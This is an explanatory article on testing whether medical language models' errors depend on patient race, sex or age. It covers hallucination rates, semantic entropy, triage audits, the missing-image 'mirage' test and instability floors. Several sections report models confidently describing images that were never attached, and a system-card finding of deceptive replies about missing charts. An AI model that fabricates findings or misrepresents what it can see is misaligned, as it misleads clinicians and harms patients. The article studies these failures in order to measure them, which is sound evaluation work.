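# Whether the errors of medical AI follow patient group, and how to test it

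## What random and systematic error mean for a clinical language model

A large language model is a program, trained on a large body of text, that writes replies to written prompts. Doctors, hospitals and patients use these models to turn recordings of consultations into clinical notes, help sort arriving patients by urgency (triage), suggest diagnoses and treatment plans, and answer questions that people type in at home. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66% of American physicians use them. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) describes diagnostic use in a primary care practice. "Clinical language model" here means any model that does this work, whether or not it was built for medicine.

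Clinical language models make mistakes, which may fall on patients at random or follow race, sex, age, language or some other group membership. Testing for such a pattern takes different evidence from counting the mistakes.

### Hallucinations and omissions

A hallucination is content in a model's output that is false or that its input does not support. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a published hospital case, in which the model wrongly reported an "irregular pulse" among the patient's emergency department findings. An omission is clinically relevant information that the output should contain but does not. Examples are a penicillin allergy that a patient tells the doctor about but the model leaves out of its note of the visit, and a critical test missing from a treatment plan.

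Usage of the term "hallucination" varies. In *Hallucinations in medical devices*, Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration count an error as a hallucination only if it is plausible, and divide hallucinations into impactful and benign ones. Requiring plausibility makes sense for device safety, since plausible errors are the kind clinicians miss. But plausibility depends on the reader, as they acknowledge, and a count of errors across patient groups is better without that extra source of variation.

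*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports a large hand count of errors in 450 notes that GPT-4 wrote, mostly from transcripts of mock primary care consultations. Two clinicians checked every sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination. Of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, the notes wrongly left out 1,712 (3.45%). These percentages have different denominators, so they can't be compared directly, but the counts come to about 0.4 hallucinated sentences and 3.8 omitted ones per note. The clinicians rated 44% of the hallucinations and 16.7% of the omissions as major, meaning that they could change diagnosis or management if nobody corrected them. Because omissions were much more common overall, major omissions still outnumbered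 major hallucinations, 286 to 84.

The 1.47% needs careful reading because it averages over 18 set-ups with very different results. One set-up, in which the model extracted a list of facts before writing the note, produced 25 of the 84 major hallucinations. The model is old, and all the authors worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the baseline prompts. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarisation, reports that published hallucination rates range from this study's 1.47% to 61.6%. Part of that spread must come from the unit of counting, since a rate per sentence will nearly always be lower than a rate per document. The task also matters. For emergency stroke treatment, *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* reports mean rates of 33.6% for hallucination and 38.5% for omission when models worked alone.

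Wu and colleagues built a benchmark, NOHARM, to measure how often language models' advice could harm patients. It uses 100 cases that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists for advice, lightly rewritten to protect the patients. Panels of three physicians rated the benefit and danger of thousands of possible actions across the cases, and an automated grader checked each model's plan against those ratings. The study tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical literature before answering. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm, and more than 80% of these errors were omissions. Recommending nothing would have produced such an error in 37% of cases, more than the worst system did. The grader often marked an action as missing when the plan implied it without stating it, and Wu and colleagues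 warn against reading the figures as rates of real clinical events.

Draelos and colleagues tested four models on 222 questions from patients and found that 5% to 13% of responses were unsafe, according to the summary in *No-Harm-Jury* (2026). These errors are common enough to matter but, in the better systems, rare enough that detecting a difference between two groups of patients takes a lot of data.

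### Two questions in one word

None of these rates shows whether the errors are systematic, partly because "systematic" has two meanings. Kim and colleagues call medical hallucinations a form of "systematic errors", by analogy with physicians' cognitive biases. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) studies a class of hallucinations defined in nearly the opposite way, as claims that are wrong and *arbitrary*. In its medical example, a model is asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. With identical instructions, it sometimes names the right mutation of the KRAS protein, G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D.

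A language model normally picks each word by a weighted random draw, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and an error may not recur when the prompt is run again. Establishing whether an error recurs does not establish whether it depends on who the patient is, or vice versa.

A systematic error is one that recurs or shifts in a predictable way with some feature of the input. A random error is one whose occurrence does not depend on the feature under study, which here is the patient's group. A group-dependent error is a systematic error whose rate, kind or direction changes with the patient's group when the clinical facts are the same. Under these definitions, an error that a model repeats every time, for every patient, is random with respect to group, even though it is systematic with respect to something else, such as the drug or the length of the record.

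The table sets out the four combinations. Apart from sotorasib, the examples are invented.

| | Error does not depend on group | Error depends on group |
|---|---|---|
| **Comes and goes between identical runs** | The model names the wrong target for sotorasib in some runs, whoever the patient is. | For the same chest pain, the plan lacks an electrocardiogram in 1 run out of 10 for a man and 3 out of 10 for a woman. |
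| **Returns in every identical run** | The summary of a long record always lacks the penicillin allergy, for all patients alike. | For the same blood clot in the lung, with the same symptoms, the model always suggests a clot for a man and anxiety for a woman. |

The top right cell is the easiest to miss because an intermittent error looks like noise. Suppose a researcher runs the chest pain case once as a man and once as a woman. In 63% of such attempts, both plans will include the electrocardiogram, and in 7%, only the man's plan will lack it, which would make him seem worse off. The model is nevertheless three times as likely to omit the electrocardiogram for the woman, a difference that takes many runs to show.

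### What a measure of uncertainty can detect

For the rows of the table, researchers have had a good tool since 2024. Farquhar and colleagues call it semantic entropy, and it measures how far the meanings of a model's answers scatter. The model first answers the same question several times, ten in their main experiments. A language model then compares the answers and puts two of them in one cluster if each implies the other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as a single answer to a question about the capital of France. The last step is to compute the entropy over the clusters:

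SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the probability of meaning cluster c and the sum runs over all clusters. In the simplest version p(c) is just the share of the sampled answers that fall in the cluster. Ten answers with one meaning give an entropy of 0. A split of seven to three gives 0.61, and an even split between two meanings gives 0.69.

High entropy is a warning that the answer may be arbitrary. Averaged over 30 combinations of tasks and models, semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.79, against 0.69 for entropy computed on the exact wording. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty value than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models tested are now several generations old, but the method spread. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a later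 version by Kossen and colleagues that needs less computation, and *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* applied the idea to questions about medical images. Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) tried it on questions in women's health and got 0.76, against 0.62 for perplexity, a measure based on word probabilities. However, the clustering by meaning worked in only 30% of their cases, which is a real concern for clinical use.

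Semantic entropy misses the errors in the bottom row, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time has an entropy of zero. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged that their method "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad." Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this failure in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They drew 15 extra samples for each question that a model had got wrong, and called the error self-consistent if all the samples meant the same as the original wrong answer. Across four models and two sets of trivia and science questions, semantic entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors, which is about the level of guessing or worse, and between 0.82 and 0.92 on the other errors. Larger models made about as many self-consistent errors as smaller ones but fewer inconsistent ones, so the method missed a larger share of their errors.

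Later work supports this. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), the samples for 39% to 99% of hallucinated answers, depending on the dataset, all fell into one meaning cluster. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that semantic entropy scored only 0.58 on questions that probe common misconceptions.

Reasoning may make this worse. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two models with written reasoning switched on and off and everything else unchanged. With reasoning on, the models were wrong less often, but in all ten comparisons two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match. On one set of hard science questions with four options, the chance of a match rose from 65% to 77% for the smaller model. The benchmarks covered mathematics and general knowledge, so the size of the effect in clinical work is unknown, but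 the result suggests that the errors of newer models will fall in the bottom row more often than those of 2024 models did.

Even a better detector of repeated errors would not show which column of the table an error belongs in, because it scores one prompt at a time and dependence on patient group only shows up when prompts are compared. Suppose that, for the male version of the patient with a clot in the lung, seven answers out of ten suggest a clot and three suggest anxiety, and that the split is reversed for the female version. The semantic entropy is 0.61 in both cases, because the formula uses only the sizes of the clusters, not which one is right. Yet the error rate is 30% for the man and 70% for the woman.

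### The hypothesis of random error

Let E stand for the event that the output contains an error, G for the patient's group and X for the clinical facts of the case. The hypothesis that errors are random with respect to group is then

P(E | X, G) = P(E | X)

Once the clinical facts are known, knowing the patient's group does not help predict whether the model will make an error. Statisticians call this conditional independence of error (E) and group (G) given the clinical facts (X). The probability of an error includes the model's variation between runs, so the condition applies both to errors that appear in only some runs and to errors that appear in every run. The condition can hold even if the error rate is very high, or much higher for some diseases than for others. It rules out only a difference in error rate between groups among patients with the same clinical facts.

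Whether the hypothesis is true depends on what X includes. Suppose a model errs on 2% of simple cases and 10% of complicated ones, whoever the patient is. If 20% of the cases in group A and 50% of those in group B are complicated, the overall error rates are 3.6% and 6.0%. The hypothesis is true if X includes complexity. An analyst who leaves complexity out will reject the hypothesis and attribute the difference to patient group, when it comes from the case mix. Case mix is the distribution of conditions, severity and difficulty among the patients of each group. A hospital should still care that group B experiences more errors, but the remedy is a model that handles complicated cases better.

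X can also include too much. Suppose doctors record one group's pain less fully than another's, and the analyst treats the written description of pain as the clinical fact. The comparison will then match patients whose records look alike, even though those from the first group were in more pain. It will therefore miss any error that the less complete record causes in the model's answer.

Group membership is sometimes a clinical fact. A young woman may need a pregnancy test before a CT scan, but a man who cannot become pregnant never does. A model can therefore be correct to answer differently for these two patients, so X has to include the relevant fact, and E has to mean an error by the standard that is right for that patient. This is easy for pregnancy, but doctors disagree about whether many other differences between groups should change care.

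### Two ways to test it

In the paired test, a researcher writes one case twice and changes only the cue, which is the part of the text that signals the patient's group, such as a label like "Black woman", a name or a dialect. The model answers both versions, and the flip rate is the share of pairs in which its answer changes. Case mix cannot explain a difference, because the clinical facts are the same in both versions. However, almost any edit can change a model's answer. In NOHARM, specialists chose ten changes to each case that should not have affected the recommendations, such as an extra item of medical history, and every model did worse on the altered cases. The plotted measure is the worst score over a growing number of variants, which would fall somewhat from run-to-run variation alone. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) asked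 a model 1,664 questions about patients in two equivalent wordings, and in 38 pairs one answer was right and the other wrong, although no patient's group had changed. A flip rate therefore means little unless it is compared with the instability floor, the share of answers that change when the identical prompt is run again.

The other design compares groups in real records. The researcher collects cases as they occurred, runs the model on them, and compares error rates between groups after adjusting for as much of X as the records hold. This can catch errors that a paired test misses, because real patients differ in more than a label. They also differ in how they describe symptoms, how long their histories are, and what earlier doctors chose to write down. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (Tzortzatou Nanopoulou, 2026) describes a care-management algorithm,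 from before language models, that underestimated the health needs of Black patients because it used predicted cost as a stand-in for need. Swapping the race label in an invented case might not have exposed that fault. But records never contain all of X, so two patients with the same codes may not be equally ill. Someone also has to decide which of the model's outputs are wrong, and that person's mistakes can also follow the patient's group.

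## Errors can differ between groups in rate, in kind and in direction

Suppose a triage model errs on 4% of men and 8% of women, and in both groups half of the errors overstate urgency and half understate it. Only the *rate* of error depends on group. Now suppose a model misses 10% of blood clots in the lung in each group, and instead suggests a pulled muscle to the men and anxiety to the women. The rates are equal and both wrong answers understate the urgency, but the *kind* of error, meaning the content of the wrong answer, depends on group. This can matter long after the visit, because a record of anxiety may affect how the next doctor interprets a woman's chest pain.

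Errors can also differ in *direction* when the answers lie on a scale, such as urgency or dose, and a wrong answer can be too high or too low. Direction is arguably a special case of kind, but it needs separate treatment because errors in opposite directions usually do different harm and cancel out in an average.

### Equal error rates, unequal harm

Take two invented groups of 1,000 emergency patients. A model gets the urgency wrong for 100 patients in each group, always by one level.

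| Per 1,000 patients | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Too urgent | 50 | 10 |
| Not urgent enough | 50 | 90 |
| All errors | 100 | 100 |
| Average signed error, in levels | 0 | +0.08 |

Comparing error rates shows no difference between the groups, and a larger sample would not help, because both rates are 10%. Comparing signed errors does show a difference. The Emergency Severity Index, the usual triage scale in American hospitals, runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent), so the assigned level minus the correct level is positive when the model rates a patient as less urgent than they are. The average signed error is 0 in group A and (90 − 10)/1,000 = +0.08 in group B. This small difference means that 90 patients in group B wait too long for care, against 50 in group A.

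The signed average can mislead too. A group with 5% of cases under-triaged (judged not urgent enough) and 5% over-triaged (judged too urgent) averages zero, and so does a group with 1% of each, although the first gets five times as many wrong answers. Reporting under-triage and over-triage as two separate rates is safer. *AcuityBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models judge urgency, does this because under-triage can delay care for serious conditions, while over-triage crowds emergency departments. Its results show a trade-off between the two rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest under-triage rate but a relatively high over-triage rate, and GPT-5-mini had the lowest over-triage rate but under-triaged more cases.

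A real audit found a pattern close to the invented one. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) gave open models the records of 352 children's emergency visits, then added one line of background at a time and looked for changes in the triage level. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its answer in 66 cases when the line described stable housing and in 64 when it described homelessness or unstable housing. Of the 66 changes for stable housing, 64 were towards less urgent care, while 55 of the 64 for unstable housing were towards more urgent care, a difference that the totals alone would hide. The prompt had told the model to ignore housing. These are changes from the model's own answer without the added line, so they show a difference in treatment but not which answers were wrong.

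The flip rate has the same weakness, because it counts changed answers but not the direction of the change. In *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), five models triaged 9,346 pairs of case descriptions that differed only in the patient's gender and first name. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the two patients different urgency levels in 12.0% of pairs, and Mistral-Small-3.2 did so in 12.7%. When DeepSeek's levels differed, the woman got the less urgent one 2.15 times as often as the man (roughly 8% of all pairs against 4%). For Mistral the ratio was 0.92, too close to 1 to distinguish from chance.

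Young and Matthews also compared the shares of women and men that each model put in the two most urgent levels. For DeepSeek the gap was 2.4 percentage points, well within the 5 points they had set in advance as acceptable. So the model with the most lopsided errors in the study passed a standard group comparison. The comparison is easy to pass because it detects only changes that cross the line between levels 2 and 3, and changes in opposite directions offset each other.

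### Questions about an image that is not there

Diagnoses have no natural order, so a signed average cannot summarise them. Differences in kind are easier to study with a test in which every diagnosis is an error. One such test is to ask a model about a medical image without attaching it, since the only correct reply is that the image is missing.

The medical version of this test comes from *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, 200 questions about images that were not provided. On average, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other models described the absent image without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. Asadi and colleagues call this a mirage rather than a hallucination, because the model invents the whole premise and not just a detail. The distinction makes little difference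 when counting errors, because nothing in the input supports the diagnosis in either case. They also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five types of absent medical image, 200 times each. It named diseases far more often than normal findings, and heart attacks and melanoma were among the diseases it named most often.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test that removed the images from a set of questions about charts. The o3 model gave deceptive replies in 87% of cases. OpenAI had rewarded gpt-5-thinking for admitting that it could not do a task, and that model gave deceptive replies in 9% of cases.

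Vohra (2026), in *Hearsay*, asked whether the invented diagnoses depend on who the patient is said to be. There is a reason to expect that they would. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, point out that training examples come with the right image attached, so ordinary training never rewards a model for declining. They propose that a model fills the gap by answering as if it had averaged over the images that usually go with such a question:

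p(answer | question, no image) = Σ p(answer | question, image) × p(image | question)

where the sum runs over possible images. If that is right, mentioning a patient's age, sex or race should change the diagnosis, because it changes which images are likely.

### What Vohra did and found

Vohra used the prompt from *Mirage* to tell each model, falsely, that one image was attached and to ask for a description and a final diagnosis. The supposed image was a chest X-ray, a brain MRI or a "skin mole". The neutral version of the prompt gave no information about the patient. The other 12 versions began with a sentence such as "I am a 65-year-old white man", combining two ages (32 and 65), two sexes and three races (white, Black and "brown"). Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered every version 100 times for each image type, for a total of 11,700 calls.

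The table gives the most common diagnosis in some of the main cells, with its share of the 100 replies. "None" means that the model declined all 100 times to give a diagnosis.

| Prompt | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mole, neutral | none | benign mole, 16% | benign mole, 2% |
| Mole, white man, 65 | melanoma, 94% | melanoma, 40% | none |
| Mole, white woman, 65 | melanoma, 5% | melanoma, 30% | benign mole, 1% |
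| Mole, Black man, 65 | none | seborrheic keratosis, 58% | none |
| X-ray, neutral | none | pneumonia, 7% | normal, 6% |
| X-ray, Black man, 32 | sarcoidosis, 43% | sarcoidosis, 77% | none |
| X-ray, Black woman, 32 | sarcoidosis, 13% | sarcoidosis, 77% | sarcoidosis, 3% |
| X-ray, white man, 32 | none | collapsed lung, 54% | none |
| X-ray, white woman, 32 | none | sarcoidosis, 53% | none |

Sarcoidosis is an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, and seborrheic keratosis is a harmless, wart-like growth. In one reply, Claude gave the diagnosis as sarcoidosis, "suspected, based on demographics and classic pattern". This design cannot show whether such answers reflect the true frequency of the diseases or a stereotype.

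The melanoma result does not extend to white women of the same age, for whom Claude almost never named melanoma. GPT-5.4 named sarcoidosis for Black patients, but also in 53% of replies to young white women. The overall figure combines very different rates for the three models. *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026), a Carnegie Mellon news article, reports that the models invented a diagnosis in 18% of replies, or about 2,100. Claude's cells add up to about 160 of these and Gemini's to a couple of dozen, so GPT-5.4 must have produced about nine in ten.

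### Whether a model fabricates, and which disease it names

The chance that a model names a particular disease for a particular group is a product of two factors:

P(names the disease) = P(names any disease) × P(it is this disease, if the model names one)

A group difference can come from either factor, but Claude's came almost entirely from the first. The descriptor mostly determined whether Claude gave a diagnosis at all, and Claude declined to give one every time in 30 of the 36 combinations of descriptor and image type.

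GPT-5.4's answers about moles differed between groups almost entirely in kind. The model named a diagnosis in about half of its replies for every group, so a comparison of fabrication rates would have found almost no difference. But the diagnosis was usually a benign mole for young patients, melanoma for older white patients, and seborrheic keratosis for older Black and brown patients. Doctors remove a melanoma promptly and can usually leave a seborrheic keratosis alone, so the diagnoses also differ in urgency. If all of these patients had a melanoma, a diagnosis from the model would usually be right for the older white patients and falsely reassuring for everyone else.

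The rate and kind of error both differed between patient groups in GPT-5.4's answers about X-rays and MRI scans. On X-rays, it fabricated most often for Black patients (64%), followed by white (55%) and brown patients (34%). On MRI scans, it fabricated most often for white patients (68%), followed by Black (54%) and brown patients (33%). When it invented MRI diagnoses for older patients, 98% of those for women were meningioma, a tumour that is usually benign, while 69% of those for men were glioma, which is often malignant.

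### Measuring the shift with Jensen-Shannon divergence

Vohra summarises each cell with the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Let P be the distribution of replies to the neutral prompt, Q the distribution with a descriptor added, and M the average of the two. Then

JSD = ½ Σ P(x) log₂[P(x)/M(x)] + ½ Σ Q(x) log₂[Q(x)/M(x)]

where the sums run over all possible replies x, with refusal counted as one of them. Terms with a probability of zero contribute nothing. The JSD is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no reply in common.

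The melanoma value is easy to recompute by hand. P is 100% refusals, and Q is 94% melanoma and 6% refusals, so their average, M, is 53% refusals and 47% melanoma. The first sum is log₂(1/0.53) = 0.916. The second is 0.94 × log₂(0.94/0.47) + 0.06 × log₂(0.06/0.53) = 0.940 − 0.189 = 0.751. The average of the two sums is 0.834, the highest value in the study.

The JSD of 0.834 is not specific to melanoma. The neutral prompt produced no diagnoses, so the value would be the same if Claude had spread its 94 diagnoses over ten diseases. GPT-5.4's highest JSD was 0.590, for young Black men and women on X-rays. Part of that value comes from a fall in refusals from 89 in 100 to 23. When Vohra compared only the diagnoses, the JSD was 1, which means the two sets had no disease in common. The neutral set contained only 11 diagnoses, however, so this comparison is weak evidence.

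These values measure how far each group is from the neutral prompt, not how far the groups are from each other. GPT-5.4 named sarcoidosis equally often for young Black men and young Black women, so both are far from neutral but close to each other. Some of the distance also arises because adding any descriptor made GPT-5.4 more likely to give a diagnosis. For moles, its fabrication rate rose from 19% on the neutral prompt to about 50% for every group. The evidence that errors depend on group comes from comparing the groups with each other, as in Claude's 94% for the older white man and 5% for the older white woman.

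### How much a change of wording matters

A study like this has to measure how much harmless rewording changes the answers. Vohra had planned to reword Claude's neutral X-ray prompt in three ways, but Claude refused every time, and a baseline of zero would have made any effect look infinitely large. He instead used the prompt from the cell in which each model fabricated most, reworded it in three ways, and collected 100 replies to each wording. The largest JSD between two wordings was 0.079 for Claude, 0.043 for GPT-5.4 and 0.015 for Gemini. The descriptor had produced shifts 10.5, 13.9 and 3.0 times as large. Gemini's ratio is weak evidence because it rests on three diagnoses in 100 replies.

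Another of his checks makes Claude's ratio look fragile. When he changed "skin mole" to "skin lesion" for the 65-year-old white man, Claude went from naming melanoma in 94% of replies to refusing all 100 times. Changing one noun had as large an effect as the whole description of the patient. "Lesion" is a broader word than "mole", so this isn't strictly a paraphrase, but a patient or a hospital system could easily use either. The effect in Claude appears to depend on having both the word "mole" and the descriptor. GPT-5.4, by contrast, named seborrheic keratosis for a 65-year-old brown woman in 62% of replies about a mole and 65% about a lesion.

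Vohra tried changing the noun in one cell per model, and only after seeing the main results, but the effect is still a strong reason not to trust an audit that uses a single wording. Claude would have passed completely on this cell if the audit had used only "lesion", but with only "mole" it would have seemed to diagnose melanoma in nearly every older white man who asks about his skin.

### The gap between prose and structured output

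When a model's answer goes to another program, the model usually fills in a form with named fields, called structured output, instead of writing free text. Vohra's form had seven fields, including the diagnosis, the reasoning and whether an image was present. The model could leave the diagnosis empty.

In the melanoma cell, Claude fabricated a diagnosis in 94 of 100 replies. An automated judge that read the reasoning marked 62 of those 94 as acknowledging that the image was missing. A clinician who read the reasoning might have caught the problem, but a program that read only the diagnosis field would have recorded all 94 diagnoses. An audit of the reasoning alone would have counted only the other 32 as fabrications, missing about two thirds of the total. In GPT-5.4's main X-ray cell, none of the 77 fabricated diagnoses came with an acknowledgement.

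The figure of 62 may be somewhat too high. The judge, taken from Asadi and colleagues, is also instructed to flag any uncertainty, so some of the 62 replies may have been merely cautious. Some hedges appeared in the diagnosis field, such as "pending dermoscopy" (an examination with a skin microscope), and Vohra's method of sorting answers by disease name would have removed them. The field for whether an image was present did not work as a safeguard, because Claude marked it "true" in all 100 replies, including the six refusals.

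Requiring a model to fill in a form can itself cause fabrication. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested this outside medicine by showing models a social media post with 12,400 likes but no visible replies and asking how people had reacted. GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 2% of its prose answers. It never did so on a form that offered "insufficient evidence" as an option, but did so every time on a form with required fields and no such option. Even with the option available, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fabricated in 90% of its replies, and nine open-weight models did so in 60% to 100%. The form may therefore have affected Vohra's results even though it allowed the diagnosis to be left empty. All of his calls used the form, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

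The result of comparing patient groups depends on which part of the output the auditor scores. Claude's fabrication rate for the older white man was 94% when scored by the diagnosis field and 32% when scored by the prose. If the model hedges most of its errors for one group but not for another, an audit of the prose will misjudge the difference between them.

### What the missing-image test shows about ordinary use

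The test isolates the effect of the descriptor unusually well. There are no clinical facts to match between groups, so case mix cannot explain the differences, and nobody has to judge whether a diagnosis is correct. The results show that these models could produce errors that differed by group from a description of the patient alone.

Vohra's study does not show how often models make such errors when an image is present. A real photograph of a mole may or may not override the effect of the descriptor. The prompt is also unusual because it mentions an attachment that does not exist. Asadi and colleagues noticed that models reported a missing image more often in chat interfaces than through developers' programming interfaces, but that mentioning an attachment removed this advantage. A patient who forgets to attach a photograph would usually not mention one, so the rates in Vohra's study probably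 overstate the risk to that patient.

They are more relevant to automated systems, where an upload can fail or one program can pass on a patient's details without the scan, while the surrounding text still lists an attachment. Nobody in these studies measured how often that happens, so the 94% cannot be used to calculate how many patients were harmed. The models have also changed, and Usman was testing their successors, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, in July 2026.

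Developers can greatly reduce this behaviour through training. Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same questions with blank or wrong images and trained them to decline. Across 15 training runs on 10 models, the share of invalid images that produced a mirage fell from between 45% and 88% to between 3% and 18%. But the trained models sometimes declined valid images too, and in four runs of one model they declined 3.5% to 25% of them. These refusals could also depend on the patient's group, since in Vohra's study whether Claude refused depended heavily on the descriptor. If a trained model wrongly declined to read one group's scans more often than another's, the training would have replaced a group difference in hallucinations with one in omissions.

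## How often a model disagrees with itself

Vohra ran each prompt 100 times, so he could measure how often each answer appeared. Many paired tests run each version of a case only once and count the pairs in which the answer changes. Some of those changes would also have appeared if the same version had been run twice.

*Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a clinical agent, a language model that works through a case in several steps and chooses actions at each one. The agent recommended intensive care for an invented patient whose blood test and electrocardiogram pointed to heart damage. When it was run again on exactly the same text, it did not recommend intensive care. If the second text had described a patient of another race, the change in the answer would have looked like an effect of race.

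### The flip rate and the floor

The flip rate and the instability floor both compare two answers at a time, so they are on the same scale. The flip rate compares answers to two prompts that differ only in the patient's descriptor, such as "White man, private insurance", while the floor compares answers to two identical prompts.

To estimate the floor for one case, the researcher runs the model on it R times and compares every pair of runs. If the model takes an action in k of the runs, then k(R − k) of the R(R − 1)/2 pairs disagree. For example, if the model admits the patient to hospital in three runs out of ten, 3 × 7 = 21 of the 45 pairs disagree, so the estimated floor is 47%.

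The share of tasks in which the answer changed at least once is a simpler measure, but it can only grow as the researcher adds runs, so it isn't comparable between studies with different numbers of runs. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, reports both this share and the average share of pairs of runs that differed. A small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, carried out each task five times in a simulated hospital record system. In all 43 tasks where it placed any order, the orders differed between at least two runs, and on average 78% of pairs differed. Some of the differences were technical, such as an order sent to the wrong address in the system. But in 26 of the 43 tasks, the model placed an order in some runs and none in others, which a single run could not have shown.

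### How a group effect enters the flip rate

For a yes-or-no action, the flip rate and the floor have an exact relation. Let p₀ be the probability that the model takes the action with the first descriptor, and p₁ the probability with the second. The researcher runs each version once. The answers differ if the first is yes and the second no, or the reverse:

expected flip rate = p₀(1 − p₁) + p₁(1 − p₀) = p₀ + p₁ − 2p₀p₁

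Two runs with the *same* descriptor differ with probability 2p₀(1 − p₀) for the first descriptor and 2p₁(1 − p₁) for the second. These are the two floors, and their mean is

mean floor = p₀ + p₁ − p₀² − p₁²

Subtracting the mean floor from the expected flip rate leaves p₀² + p₁² − 2p₀p₁, which is (p₁ − p₀)². So

expected flip rate = mean of the two floors + (p₁ − p₀)²

Suppose the model admits the patient with probability 0.3 under one descriptor and 0.4 under the other. Two runs with the same descriptor then disagree at a rate of 0.42 for the first and 0.48 for the second, and these floors average 0.45. The expected flip rate between descriptors is 0.46, so the group effect adds only 0.01. With no group effect, the expected flip rate would equal the floor.

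Because the effect is squared, a small one barely raises the flip rate above the floor. A flip rate no higher than the floor is therefore not evidence of fairness. If every case had the probabilities in this example, even a researcher who knew the floor exactly would need nearly 20,000 pairs to have an 80% chance of telling 46% from 45%.

The direction of the flips is much more informative. In the same example, the answer is yes only under the second descriptor in 28% of pairs, and only under the first in 18%. A signed test, such as McNemar's test, checks whether that split is more uneven than chance would produce, and needs only about 360 pairs for the same 80% chance of detecting a group effect. It works because instability alone is as likely to push a pair one way as the other. In the triage results from *EQUITRIAGE*, DeepSeek-V3.1's flips went mostly against the woman, which instability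 does not explain. Mistral-Small-3.2's flips were more evenly split, which could come from instability alone or from group effects that cancel out.

A signed test is poor at detecting effects that cancel out across cases. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated 300 cases in which the descriptor shifted the probability of an action by about 0.1. The test detected the effect in 94% of simulations when every shift went in the same direction, but in only 5% when half went in each direction. To find effects that differ from case to case, a researcher has to run each case many times under both descriptors.

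A researcher who measures the floor under only one descriptor can also miss a real effect of the descriptor. If p₀ is 0.7 and p₁ is 0.8, the expected flip rate is 0.38, which is below the first descriptor's floor of 0.42.

The relation also requires independent runs. Some researchers give both versions of a case the same seed, the number that starts the model's random draws, so the two runs share some of their randomness. This makes comparisons more precise but can push the flip rate below the floor. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) reports floors of 1.7% to 17.9% for the decision to recommend a strong opioid in four open models. Flip rates never exceeded these floors with a shared seed and were close to them with different seeds.

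A model with a low floor can still be wrong. A model that suggests anxiety as the diagnosis for every patient with a clot in the lung is wrong each time, even though its floor and flip rate for those patients are both zero.

### Floors in six models

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured how often a model disagrees with itself using FairMedAgent, software they wrote to take an agent through triage, test orders, test results, reassessment, prescribing and documentation. The test results come from a fixed file, and the other five stages each call the model. The team wrote 16 cases, most of them designed to range from clear to borderline decisions, and scored six yes-or-no actions in each.

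The primary model, which the calling software identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, ran ten times on every case with the descriptor unchanged. Comparing pairs of runs gave 16 × 6 × 45 = 4,320 comparisons, and 374 of them showed a disagreement (8.7%, 95% confidence interval 5.6% to 11.7%). Five other models ran on the same cases, also ten times each except for Claude Sonnet 5, which ran six times. The table gives the percentage of pairs of identical runs that disagreed. "Drug caution" is a warning about prescribing a controlled substance.

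| Model | Intensive care | Any opioid | Referral | High urgency | Admission | Drug caution | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 7.6 | 14.2 | 17.9 | 8.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 4.2 | 20.0 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 | 9.0 | 33.1 | 43.9 | 22.1 | 14.9 | 21.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.7 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 4.6 | 14.7 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 10.4 | 2.5 |
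| Phi-3 mini | 6.3 | 11.1 | 44.4 | 31.0 | 31.3 | 18.1 | 23.7 |

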